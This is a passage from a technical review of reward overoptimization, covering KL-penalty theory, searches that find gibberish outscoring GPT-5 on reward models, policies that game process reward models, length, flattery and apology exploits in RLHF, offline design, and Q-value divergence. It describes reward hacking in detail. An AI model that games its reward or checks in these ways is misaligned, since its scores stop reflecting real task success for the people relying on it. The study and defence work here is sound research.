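To construct such a policy, choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of scoring above it to $c/t$, leaving everything else in proportion. Each of these replies scores at least $t$, so together they add about $c$ or more to the average. The divergence is roughly

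$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}$$

For heavy-tailed scores, $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ increases, whereas the divergence for light-tailed scores does not. The table compares a heavy tail, $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$, with a light one, $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$, for $c = 10$.

| Threshold $t$ | Share of replies above it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
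|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

The average score rises by at least 10 in all four cases. With the heavy tail, the policy in the second row is almost identical to the starting policy by KL divergence, but its rare extreme replies are far out in the tail, with scores above a million. The learned reward can therefore grow without limit while the average true reward barely changes, as long as the true reward has no comparable extremes.

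The result depends on the choice of divergence. Huang and colleagues use the χ² divergence, which is half the average squared difference between 1 and the ratio of new to old probabilities. For the heavy tail in the table, this divergence rises from about 50,000 in the first row to 50 million in the second, so these policies would not count as close under a χ² penalty.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Under the heavy tail, the starting policy scores above a million once in $10^{18}$ replies, so sampling alone would never produce such a reply to reinforce. A limit on reply length also gives the scores a maximum, so their distribution can resemble a heavy-tailed one only up to that point.

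### Light tails and the independence assumption

A small KL divergence does limit the gain when scores are light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues also proved a more optimistic result for this case. If the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the average true reward of the best policy under a KL penalty grows without limit as the penalty gets weaker, despite the error.

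This seems to conflict with the fall that Gao and colleagues observed, since the open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error and the true reward are not independent. They add that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, in which case the first theorem could explain the fall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, 2024) likewise found that the tail of the error determines whether excessive optimization is useless or harmful.

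For the true reward to rise and then fall as the learned reward increases, the relationship between the error and the true reward must change at high scores. A fixed correlation is not enough. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the earlier results to the case where the error and the true reward are correlated and jointly normal. The expected true reward is then a linear function of the learned reward, so it can rise or fall but not do both.

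Kwa and colleagues give an example of how easily this can happen. The true reward has a standard normal distribution. When it is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and otherwise there is no error. Both quantities are light-tailed, and the error averages zero at every level of true reward. But a learned reward above 10 is more than $10^{16}$ times as likely to come from an input with a true reward between −1 and 1 and a large error as from one with a true reward above 10. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore never yields a true reward much above 1.

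Answer length creates a stronger dependence between the error and the true reward, because it can raise the error while lowering the true reward. In the earlier example, where the training data stop at the peak, every step past the peak does both, so optimization can do harm even without a heavy tail.

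## What optimizing against language reward models has found

Several research groups have optimized against language reward models and examined the highest-scoring replies. Optima close to the reward model's training data should look different from those far from it, so the results help show which kind an optimizer finds.

### What to expect from near and far optima

| | Near optimum | Far optimum on a steady slope |
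|---|---|---|
| Distance from ordinary text | A few edits from a normal reply | Unlike any reply that raters saw |
| Score along the way | Rises sharply over a short distance | Keeps rising as the reply gets stranger |
| Random strange inputs | Rarely score well | Often score well |
| Same flaw in other reward models | Yes for patterns in the data, no for quirks of one network | Yes for trends in the data, no for slopes that the data don't determine |

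The third row follows from linear extrapolation. If the score is roughly linear far from the data, it rises in some random directions and falls in others, so strange inputs should get widely varying scores, and a sizable fraction should score higher than ordinary replies. Layer normalization would reduce this spread because it limits how high any score can go.

Transfer between reward models is the weakest of these tests, because whether a flaw transfers depends more on whether it came from the comparisons than on how far it is from the training data. Two models fitted to similar comparisons may both overrate the word "therefore" in a reply close to the data, and may both overrate a hundred-page reply far from it.

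The reward model could also overrate a rare pattern of strange text far from its training data. Most other strange text would score badly, and the score would not rise steadily as replies got closer to that pattern.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test in April 2026. They mainly targeted Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models. They used reinforcement learning to search for high-scoring text, with the search set up so that the text was gibberish from the start. They ran two versions of the search and repeated both on a second reward model from the same family, built on the language model Qwen3-8B.

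For each of 100 prompts, the test compared GPT-5's answer with eight strings of random tokens and eight pieces of gibberish from each search. The table gives the average scores and how often a string scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Reply | Llama-based model | Beat GPT-5 | Qwen-based model | Beat GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
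| Gibberish, search 1 | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, search 2 | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The second search produced repeated programming terms, punctuation and scraps of several languages. The Llama-based model scored this text 43.75 and GPT-5's story 30.63.

The second search's gibberish scores an average of 26.3 points higher than GPT-5's answers. Taken literally, under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means a human rater would choose the GPT-5 answer about once in 260 billion comparisons.

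This text is, by any ordinary reading, far from the replies that raters compared, but text doesn't score highly just because it is strange. On the Llama-based model, scores for the eight random strings for a prompt typically spanned less than 2 points, while the first search's gibberish scored 37 points above their average. The second search's text averaged −18.15 before training, well below random tokens, and training then raised its score by about 62 points. High-scoring gibberish is therefore a very small part of all gibberish, and finding it took a search.

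### A jump at the end of the text

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the score builds up gradually as the text gets longer. They cut the first search's gibberish short at intervals of 256 tokens and scored each piece with the Llama-based model. The shortest pieces averaged below zero, and longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values. At every length up to 1,792 tokens, the average was lower than for GPT-5's answers. It then jumped from about +7 at 1,792 tokens to above +30 at the full 2,048.

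Most of the gain came in the last eighth of the text. If the reward had risen steadily from the random-string average to +33.64 at full length, it would already have reached about +29 by token 1,792.

This jump, together with the low scores of random strings, suggests that the gibberish is a rare pattern far from the data rather than the end of a steady rise in score. The evidence for the jump is narrower than the evidence for the high scores because it comes from one of the two searches on one of the two reward models. Cutting a reply short also removes its ending, so the jump might depend on how the text ends rather than on its length. The search also scored only finished text, so nothing in training encouraged high scores for the earlier pieces.

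In the second search, the average score rose over the course of training as the policy learned which text scored better, so the jump also doesn't mean that the optimizer found the pattern in one lucky step. Training changes many tokens at once, and it can move through a series of increasingly high-scoring texts that shortening the finished text would not reveal.

### Whether reward models share their flaws

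Zhang and colleagues trained each search against the reward model it targeted, so their results show that both models overrate some gibberish, but not that it is the same gibberish. Some flaws are clearly specific to one model. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack by Bukharin and colleagues (2025) that trained a language model to write replies that one reward model scores highly and others score lower.

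In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) measured how much ten open reward models agree. They asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. The vocabularies held about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including code fragments, emoji and pieces of words. Because they tried every one-token reply, no optimizer could have found one that scored higher.

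The highest-scoring single-token replies were mostly sensible. One model gave its highest score to "LOVE" and another to "freedom", so in these two models even an exhaustive search ended at words a person might choose. Strange inputs did badly at this length, and the second model gave its lowest scores mainly to fragments of code. In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored much higher than average. Longer replies give an optimizer more room to leave ordinary language. They are too numerous to try one by one, so Christian and colleagues used a gradient-guided search, and its highest-scoring results were often ungrammatical.

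The ten reward models' rankings of people, things and concepts from Wikipedia agreed only in part. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.55 by Kendall's measure, so they put about 78% of pairs in the same order. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another "Gödel, Escher, Bach". Models that shared a pretrained base agreed more than their benchmark rankings alone would predict, so they may share flaws that they didn't learn from human comparisons.

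Two models that agree on ordinary items may still disagree on the most extreme scores. A second network usually gave the images that fooled AlexNet the same label, but seldom with the same near-certain confidence. Similarly, gibberish that one reward model scores extremely high might get a high score from a second model, but not an extreme one.

### Why an earlier search found much less

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues looked for extreme scores in two older reward models and found little evidence of them. Both models scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, also scored 16,000 replies of up to 133 tokens from a Llama 2 chat model. The smaller model's scores for random strings and Starling's scores for the replies were close to normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify, because high scores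 were somewhat more common than in a normal distribution and there was one outlier.

Kwa and colleagues then ran a gradient-guided search for high-scoring strings of 133 tokens. The best one scored 2.24. They calculated that a policy writing this string 1% of the time, and behaving normally otherwise, would raise its average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. By the formula for best-of-n sampling, choosing the best of about 1.7 million ordinary replies has the same divergence, and it would raise the score far more.

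The paper reports a gain of 0.0257, but its figures give 0.019, which is 1% of the difference between the best score (2.2377) and the ordinary average (0.3329). The gain is tiny either way. Taking 1% of their sum instead gives 0.0257, so the ordinary average was probably −0.3329 and the minus sign was left out. The adjacent formula for the divergence has the same kind of error.

The light-tailed samples are consistent with what Zhang and colleagues found two years later. A sample of 30,000 strings will probably miss any pattern rarer than about one in 43,000. The random strings in the 2026 experiment looked just as harmless, although other strings scored far higher. Sampling shows how a reward model scores typical strange text, but it gives almost no information about the strangest text an optimizer could find.

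Length is one likely cause of the difference between the two searches, since the 2024 search could use only 133 tokens. In the one case where Zhang and colleagues tested shorter pieces of the gibberish, even 1,792 tokens did not beat GPT-5. A search limited to 133 tokens could not have found that pattern, although it might have found a different one.

Kwa and colleagues improved individual strings over 1,000 rounds. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a policy on 512 scored replies at every step. Their search used only scores, which gave it less information about each string than gradients would have, but whatever worked for one prompt could carry over to the next, so the policy could build on thousands of strings.

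Finally, the newer reward model's scores cover a wider range. It scored GPT-5's answers about 21 points above random strings, whereas the best string in the 2024 search scored about 2.6 points above an ordinary reply. Since the two groups tested different reward models, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the searches. Kwa and colleagues warned that a more powerful search might find higher scores.

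### What the gibberish would cost a normal policy

A typical KL penalty would outweigh even a score of +44 for gibberish. The best string that Kwa and colleagues found was so improbable that each token added about 10 nats to the KL divergence. If 2,048 tokens of gibberish were equally improbable per token, a policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 206 nats. Its average score would rise by only 0.26 if its other replies were as good as GPT-5's, while a penalty strength of 0.05 would subtract about 10 points.

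The true KL penalty is probably smaller, because repetitive gibberish becomes easier to predict as it goes on. But it would have to be about 40 times smaller for the reward gain to offset it. Zhang and colleagues switched off the KL penalty in their searches, so their results show what a reward model overrates, but not what ordinary training would lead a policy to write.

### Three levels of pressure on process reward models

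In March 2026, Tiwari and colleagues tested process reward models, which score the steps of a solution, against different amounts of optimization. They first made edits without optimization, then used gradients to search for tokens to add, and finally used reinforcement learning.

Rewording a solution hardly changed the scores, but neither did some changes that should have mattered. Deleting the question and leaving only the solution lowered the average score by 0.07 on one model and 0.20 on another, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though there is no way to tell whether a solution answers a missing question.

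They optimized a single 100-token string to raise the scores of eight flawed solutions at once, then added it to flawed solutions to eight new problems.

| Reward model | Original problems, before | After | New problems, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

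On the smallest model, the string worked almost as well on new problems, so it did not depend on details of the original eight solutions. The strings consisted mostly of formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". These are common in correct solutions too, but not for a hundred tokens in a row.

The high scores were also fairly stable. Tiwari and colleagues made small changes to the optimized string and measured how much of the surrounding region still scored well. By their measure, the high-scoring region was 2.2 times as large as the one around random tokens. An overrated pattern can therefore keep its high score after small changes even if it is hard to find by chance.

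The search had little success against the two larger models. On the Qwen model, the optimized string scored even worse than no string at all. Because the search was meant to raise the score, this result shows that the search failed, and a better one might have succeeded.

Reinforcement learning exposed a weakness in the Qwen reward model that the token search had missed. Within 100 training steps, the policy's reward reached its maximum of 1.0 while its accuracy fell to zero. It answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward model looks for the first wrong step, and this sentence contains no mathematics that could be wrong. The token search could not find this exploit because it always kept the flawed solution, which the policy could leave out.

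That exploit doesn't fit well as either a local flaw or an extrapolated trend. The sentence is a common way to open a solution, but it would be very unusual as the whole solution. Even a perfect detector of wrong steps would give it full marks. The mistake was to assume that a response without errors had solved the problem.

Training against the small Skywork reward model produced long, elaborate and mostly wrong solutions. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded the solutions without changing their meaning, 43% of the reward gain disappeared. That part of the gain resembles an optimum close to the training data, because such a small change removes it. Even the policy trained against the most easily fooled reward model wrote readable mathematics rather than strings of connecting words.

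### What ordinary training exploits

Training a language model on human preferences usually produces readable exploits. Wang and colleagues say the most common kind amplifies surface traits, such as length and flattery, and Miao and colleagues add needless repetition and excessive caution. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* includes a case study in which the policy added apologies so persistently that training collapsed.

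These exploits lie at different distances from a normal reply. An apology adds only a few words, while extra length can take a reply well outside the range that raters saw. The starting policy already produces all of them sometimes. Some of its replies are a little longer or more apologetic than others, so training can reinforce those and repeat the process. With a fluent policy, training has no similar starting point for gibberish, because almost every step towards it from normal language lowers the reward model's score.

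Kwa and colleagues trained a language model on a reward to which they had added a deliberately heavy-tailed error, based on how often a reply used the word "the". They used a KL penalty that adjusted automatically towards a fixed target. Midway through training, the replies were reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later they contained little else, and the reward had passed a billion. Before the policy produced nonsense, it went through a series of readable replies, each scoring higher than the last. Limiting the size of the reward would have prevented this. The word-count error is also much simpler than any flaw a trained reward model is likely to have.

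*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a more ordinary use of the reward model that rated gibberish at +44. It trained two chat models against that reward model, using 51,200 sampled replies of at most 512 tokens, too short for the 2,048-token patterns in the gibberish study. The chat models also started from fluent text, and the training objective penalized KL divergence. It is still unknown whether such a policy would eventually reach gibberish with longer replies, more training and no penalty.

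### Whether exploits stand apart in internal features

A reply that exploits the reward model may read normally to a person and still have unusual features inside the model. Miao and colleagues found that their reward model's features separated exploiting replies, as identified by GPT-4, from normal ones across four language models and 15 datasets. Normal replies from after reinforcement learning mostly stayed close to the cluster of replies from before it, so training alone doesn't push replies out of that cluster.

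Miao and colleagues used the distance in a statistical test that marks a reply as an exploit if fewer than 1% of ordinary replies would lie that far out. To calculate that percentage, they assumed that the features of ordinary replies follow a normal distribution. They used the share of marked replies as a warning during training.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* found a similar separation in the features of a policy rather than a reward model. The researchers sorted replies by hand into exploiting and normal ones, and measured how similar their features were. The average similarity was 0.67 between two exploiting replies, 0.75 between two normal ones, and 0.45 between an exploiting reply and a normal one. We would expect exploiting replies to be this similar to each other if the policy had settled on one trick, such as apologizing, and used it everywhere.

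These separations are weaker evidence than they might seem that a learned reward breaks far from its training data. The same work found that the features of preferred and rejected replies also differ, so some of the gap may reflect that exploiting replies are bad, not that they are unfamiliar. Small edits can also separate replies, as the recognizable rewordings in the experiments on preference instability showed. Both tests compared exploiting replies with a policy's normal replies, not with the comparisons that trained the reward model. A reply full of apologies could be far from the normal replies but close to the training comparisons, if the raters had seen many apologies and happened to prefer the replies that contained them.

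## What optimizing designs and robot actions has found

Engineering design and robot control give an optimizer more freedom than language does. It can lengthen a robot's leg or increase a motor's force by any amount, and it has no fluent starting policy that keeps it near ordinary inputs. Experiments in both fields therefore test whether a learned reward keeps rising as the optimizer moves away from the reward's training data.

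### Searching for a better design in a fixed dataset

Suppose a laboratory has measured how strongly thousands of DNA sequences bind to a protein, and wants to find a sequence that binds more strongly than any of them. New measurements are expensive, so the laboratory fits a network to its existing data and searches for a sequence that the network scores highly. Researchers call this offline model-based optimization, or offline design. The network is the learned reward, and the real binding strength is the true reward.

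The simplest method fits the network by minimizing its squared error on the measured designs. Gradient ascent then changes a design $x_t$ in small steps of size $\eta$, usually starting from one of the best designs in the dataset:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, \nabla_x \hat r(x_t)$$

Most studies use tasks from the Design-Bench benchmark. In its Ant and D'Kitty tasks, a design is a list of about 60 numbers that describe the limbs of a simulated robot. In the Hopper task, it is the 5,126 weights of a robot's controller, and in TF-Bind-8 it is a DNA sequence of eight letters. To leave room for improvement, researchers usually hide the best designs from the network. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Optimization of Ensembles for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kolli, 2023) used only the worst 15,005 of the 25,009 Ant designs for training. Scores are usually scaled so that 0 is the worst design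 in the full dataset, including the hidden designs, and 1 is the best.

### How far results fall short of predictions

Papers on offline design usually report the true scores of the designs they propose, but not the predicted scores. We can still detect a gap between the two when gradient ascent starts from the best known designs and ends with designs whose true scores are lower, because each step is meant to raise the predicted score.

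On the Ant task in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), the best training design scored 0.565, but the best of 128 designs from plain gradient ascent scored 0.293. Gradient ascent's best design also scored slightly below the best training design on D'Kitty, but above it on the other five tasks.

Reporting the best of 128 designs hides many failures. *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization* (Yao, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) also tested each method when it could propose only one design. Plain gradient ascent then did worse than the best known design on seven of eight tasks. On the Branin function, a standard test problem with two inputs, gradient ascent averaged −245, compared with −13 for the best known point and about −308 for the worst point in the allowed square.

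In another task, Yao and colleagues searched for molecules that score highly on a measure that rewards poor solubility in water and penalizes rings of atoms. Only 6.7% of the molecules in the dataset had a carbon ring, and 2.7% had at least two. The network's typical error was 4.6 over all molecules, 16.5 over those with a ring and 25.5 over those with at least two. For comparison, the best molecule in the dataset scored 11.3. One search that didn't account for these larger errors chose a molecule with two rings. Yao and colleagues suggest that it made this mistake because the dataset had so few examples with rings.

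The same search averaged −52.5 when it was limited to one molecule, but the best of its 128 proposals averaged 135.3. The search had therefore reached a region with some excellent molecules, but the network's scores did not identify them.

*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, November 2026) provides a more realistic test. A learned model predicts an aircraft wing's lift-to-drag ratio in about a second, while the full simulation takes about 30 processor-core hours. When a search picked wings using the model alone, the simulation returned a valid score for 0%, 26% and 37% of them at low, medium and high loads. The rest failed mostly because the software could not build a usable grid around the wing or the airflow calculation did not finish. The same grid procedure worked for 999 of 1,000 wings from the original data that had already been simulated successfully.

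The model's developers had trained it only on successful simulations, so it had no examples of failed ones, though a failed simulation doesn't prove that a wing could not fly. The model's predictions could still be accurate for unusual wings that did simulate, and in one search they stayed within 0.5% of the simulated results. Yang and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which wings would fail. Given a failing wing and a successful one, these classifiers rated the failing wing as more likely to fail 65–71% of the time on the original data, but between 41% and 75% of the time on wings that optimizers had proposed. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

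### Two descriptions of the same failure

Researchers attribute this failure both to adversarial examples and to designs outside the training data. Trabucco and colleagues write that it is easy to find a design that "fools" the model, and they call such inputs both adversarial and out of distribution. In *RoMA*, Yu, Ahn and colleagues (2021) attribute the failure to adversarial examples that arise because neural networks are not smooth, but add that the search mostly takes designs outside the dataset. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) mentions only the departure from the data.

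Even a tiny change can take a design out of distribution, as happens with adversarial images. We therefore can't tell from the label "out of distribution" whether the optimizer moved a short distance or a long one.

The proposed remedies are more informative. Making the network smoother should help if the overrated designs come from steep, local errors in its scores. It should help much less if the scores rise gradually over a long distance, in which case something else must lower the network's scores for distant designs.

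### Lowering the score where the search ends

Trabucco and colleagues' method, conservative objective models (COMs), lowers the network's predictions at the points that gradient ascent reaches. During training, it repeatedly takes designs from the dataset $D$ and runs 50 steps of ascent on the current network. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of the resulting points. The network then minimizes

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[(\hat r(x)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[\hat r(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\hat r(x)]\Big)$$

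The first term fits the measurements. The second lowers the scores of the points that ascent reached and raises the scores of the training designs, so that the network doesn't just lower every prediction. In practice, the method adjusts $\alpha$ automatically to keep the average score of the reached points from exceeding that of the training designs by more than a fixed margin.

In the earlier example, where the data stop at the reward's peak, the true reward is $2x - x^2$, and the network's prediction keeps rising with a slope of 0.5 beyond $x = 1$. With a step size of 0.05, 50 steps of ascent from $x = 1$ lead to $x = 2.25$, where the network predicts 1.625 and the true reward is −0.56. If the method lowers the prediction there to 0.5 during training, the straight line from $x = 1$ to that point slopes downward, and ascent no longer leaves the data. The method has in effect added a training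 example beyond the peak without taking a measurement there.

Trabucco and colleagues proved that, under several assumptions and with a large enough $\alpha$, the average predicted reward at the points the search reaches is no higher than the average true reward there. This guarantee covers only the region that the search explored during training. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) criticize the method for this in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, because that region is only a small part of the space outside the data.

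The Branin results suggest that this limitation matters. When Yao and colleagues ran COMs on that task, the single design it proposed scored −3,099 on average. No point in the allowed square scores below about −308, so the search must have left the square.

### Making the network smooth

RoMA, short for robust model adaptation, instead tries to make the network smooth around each design. Its first stage adds random noise $\delta$ to the training designs and fits the network under the worst small change to its weights:

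$$\min_{\phi}\; \max_{\tilde\phi \text{ near } \phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D,\,\delta}\big[(\hat r_{\tilde\phi}(x+\delta)-y)^2\big]$$

This makes predictions less sensitive to small changes in either the design or the weights. In the second stage, RoMA slightly changes the weights again before each step of the search, choosing

$$\phi_t = \arg\min_{\tilde\phi \text{ near } \phi}\; \|\nabla_x \hat r_{\tilde\phi}(x_t)\| + \alpha\big(\hat r_{\tilde\phi}(x_t) - \hat r_{\phi_{t-1}}(x_t)\big)^2$$

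The first term flattens the score around the current design $x_t$, and the second keeps the predicted score there from changing much.

Smoothing would remove a narrow spike next to the data, but it only delays the harm from a long slope. If it reduced the slope beyond $x = 1$ in the example from 0.5 to 0.1, the search would reach only $x = 1.25$ after 50 steps, where the true reward is 0.94. After 500 steps it would reach $x = 3.5$, where the true reward is −5.25. The delay may be shorter in practice, because RoMA moves designs with Adam, an optimization method that largely cancels the overall size of the gradient.

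Trabucco and colleagues raised another objection to smoothing. If the true reward changes abruptly, a smooth network can't match it. For example, a robot that walks well may fall over after a small change to one joint.

### Which remedy does better

Yu and colleagues compared the two remedies with plain gradient ascent on six tasks. The table gives the true score of the best of 128 designs, in each task's own units.

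| Task | Best known design | Plain ascent | COMs | RoMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescent protein | 3.15 | 2.89 | 3.31 | 3.36 |
| Molecule activity | 6.56 | 6.64 | 6.88 | 6.89 |
| Superconductor | 73.9 | 89.6 | 110.0 | 103.9 |
| Hopper controller | 1,362 | 1,051 | 2,396 | 2,467 |
| Ant | 108.5 | 399.9 | 378.8 | 468.5 |
| D'Kitty | 215.9 | 390.7 | 341.4 | 384.3 |

RoMA scored higher than COMs on five tasks, but on three of those the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. Its clearest advantage was on Ant, where plain ascent also beat COMs. On these numbers alone, RoMA's smoothing looks at least as good as COMs' approach of lowering the scores of distant designs.

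Later comparisons did not reproduce this. The next table shows Dao and colleagues' results for plain ascent, COMs and RoMA, alongside three newer methods from *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026). Scores are again for the best of 128 designs, but on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Best known design | Plain ascent | COMs | RoMA | RaM (2025) | ROOT (2025) | DAR (2026) |
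|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.303 | 0.897 | 0.569 | 0.940 | 0.958 | 0.941 |
| TF-Bind-8 | 0.439 | 0.980 | 0.955 | 0.665 | 0.982 | 0.977 | 0.988 |
| TF-Bind-10 | 0.467 | 0.651 | 0.645 | 0.550 | 0.675 | 0.652 | 0.686 |

On Ant, RoMA now barely improved on the best known design, while COMs greatly improved on it. The two comparisons used different versions of the benchmark, with 12,300 Ant designs in the RoMA experiments and about 25,000 in the version that Trabucco and colleagues used. In Yao and colleagues' test with one design per method, COMs beat RoMA on six of eight tasks.

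Dao and colleagues also tested another kind of smoothing, which penalizes the network if small changes to its weights alter its average prediction. They added it to 11 existing methods on four tasks, and it improved the score in 35 of 44 cases, by 1.9 points out of 100 on average. On Ant, where plain ascent failed worst, it raised the score only from 0.303 to 0.320. Smoothing might have helped more if steep local flaws had caused most of that failure, although this method makes predictions less sensitive to changes in the weights, which doesn't necessarily make them less sensitive to changes in the design.

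The newer methods neither flatten the score nor lower it at the points that ascent reaches. RaM and DAR train the network to rank designs correctly instead of predicting their exact scores, much as a language reward model learns from comparisons. DAR concentrates on comparisons between the best designs in the dataset and the rest. For a better design $x_1$ and a worse one $x_2$, its loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; \beta - (\hat r(x_1) - \hat r(x_2))\big)$$

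which is zero once the better design leads by the margin $\beta$. ROOT doesn't use ascent on a score at all. It learns to translate poor designs into good ones.

DAR still uses gradient ascent on a similar plain network, yet it scored 0.941 on Ant, plausibly because training on rankings gave the network a better trend to extrapolate. If so, moving away from the training data is harmful only when the search follows a wrong trend.

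Lyu and colleagues also trained networks on the worst 60% of designs for the Branin function and measured how often each network ranked a near-optimal design below a worse one. The error rate rose as they included designs farther from the training data, for DAR as well as for the other methods. They also derived an upper bound on this error that grows with the distance between the best designs and the data, and they interpret it as an unavoidable weakness of offline design. But an upper bound doesn't prove that the error must grow with distance.

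### How errors feed back into a learned value

In reinforcement learning for robots, the learned reward is often a value function, written $Q(s,a)$ for the future reward expected after action $a$ in situation $s$. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed dataset of recorded steps. Each record contains a situation $s$, the action $a$ taken there, the immediate reward $r$ and the next situation $s'$. Training moves the estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

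$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, gives later rewards a little less weight.

The maximum covers every action in $s'$, but the dataset may contain only one. If the network overrates an action that nobody tried, the target includes the error. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 10 raises the target by 9.9, and later updates pass most of that on to earlier states. A robot that could act would try the overrated action and learn that it was poor, but an offline dataset never provides that correction.

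The error can also grow as it spreads, because raising the network's estimate at one input changes its estimates at others. Suppose an update that raises the estimated value of a recorded action by one unit also raises the estimate for the untried action in its target by $k$ units. The prediction moves one unit toward the target, but the target moves $\gamma k$ units away. If $\gamma k$ is greater than 1, the gap widens with every update.

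Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and $k = 4.5$, the effect on a distant point that Yue and colleagues calculated for a network without layer normalization. If each update raises the prediction by a tenth of its gap from the target, the target rises by about 45% of that gap, so the gap becomes 1.35 times as large. After 50 updates, it is about 2.8 million times its original size. If $k$ were 0.5, the gap would shrink by about 5% per update, and training would stabilize.

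### Predicting when values diverge

Real datasets contain many records that affect one another. Yue and colleagues extended the condition to this case using a matrix

$$A = \gamma\, G(X^*, X) - G(X, X)$$

$X$ contains the recorded situations and actions, and $X^*$ contains the next situations paired with their highest-valued actions. Each entry of $G$ measures how strongly an update at one input changes the prediction at another. Values diverge if $A$ has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, which means some pattern of errors reinforces itself. With a single record, this condition reduces to $\gamma k > 1$.

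The theory assumes that, after an initial period, the highest-valued actions stop changing and the matrix settles into a fixed pattern. Yue and colleagues observed this on simulated robot tasks, although they could not fully explain it. The chosen actions always moved to the border of the allowed set.

The theory also predicts how fast the values grow. For a two-layer network trained with ordinary gradient descent, the inverse of the value should fall linearly to zero at a specific step. The researchers fitted a line to steps 450–500 of one run and predicted a collapse at step 605. The network's values and weights became undefined at that step as training continued. For a three-layer network trained with Adam, the values grew roughly with the cube of the number of steps, as predicted.

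This is the clearest evidence that a learned reward can grow steadily on unfamiliar inputs instead of jumping at a rare flaw. It differs from the straight-line growth along a ray because the allowed actions are bounded, so the chosen actions can't move farther from the data once they reach the border. Their values keep growing because training keeps changing the network. The shape of the network still matters because its nearly linear behaviour far from the data lets a small update near the data cause a large change at the border.

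### What stopped the divergence

Adding layer normalization kept the largest eigenvalue low and the values stable in the main example, a simulated walking robot. Weight decay and dropout, two common ways to prevent overfitting, made little difference.

Forcing the robot to imitate the recorded actions can also prevent divergence, but it limits performance. In a large maze task, weak imitation scored decently at first, but then the values diverged and the score fell to zero. Strong imitation kept the score at zero because the recorded paths were too poor to copy. Weak imitation with layer normalization performed well and stayed stable. Across six maze tasks, the normalized version averaged 80.8, compared with 29.6 for the original method.

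Yue and colleagues also removed data at random from nine robot datasets, which makes training more likely to rely on unfamiliar situations and actions. With only 1% of the data, values diverged in every method they tested, including those designed to keep the robot close to recorded behaviour or to estimate values cautiously. Layer normalization raised one method's total score from about 50 to 300 and another's from 70 to 228, but it changed the scores only slightly with the full datasets. The earlier measurements of chosen actions showed that layer normalization can limit the values without moving the highest-valued actions away from the border.

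### Why far failures are more common here than in language

A gradient search can move every coordinate of a design or action to raise the score, as far as the limits allow, whereas a language policy can change only through text it already sometimes writes.

The networks are also simpler than language reward models. COMs and DAR both use two hidden layers of 2,048 units with ReLU or a close variant, and Yue and colleagues' divergence results are for ReLU networks without normalization. The theorems on linear extrapolation cover similar networks, but language reward models are built on transformers, which normalize their internal vectors.

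An offline value function learns from targets that contain its own highest estimates, so each update can make an overrated action more overrated. A language reward model's errors usually don't grow this way, because the model stays fixed while the policy trains against it.

The design benchmarks also make far failures more likely because they hide the best designs from the network, so a successful search has to go beyond the training data. How far it has to go depends on the task. TF-Bind-8 has only 65,536 possible eight-letter DNA sequences, and Kolli's training set contained about half of them. Almost every missing sequence therefore differs by one letter from several measured ones, and plain ascent scored 0.980. For ten-letter sequences, the training set covered about 5% of the possibilities, and plain ascent scored 0.651, slightly below the best newer method. On Ant, where the search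 can change 60 numbers continuously, plain ascent scored 0.303, while the newer methods scored about 0.95. The tasks differ in other ways, but plain ascent fell furthest behind on the one where it could move furthest from the training data.

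## Whether a capable agent would exploit its own learned values

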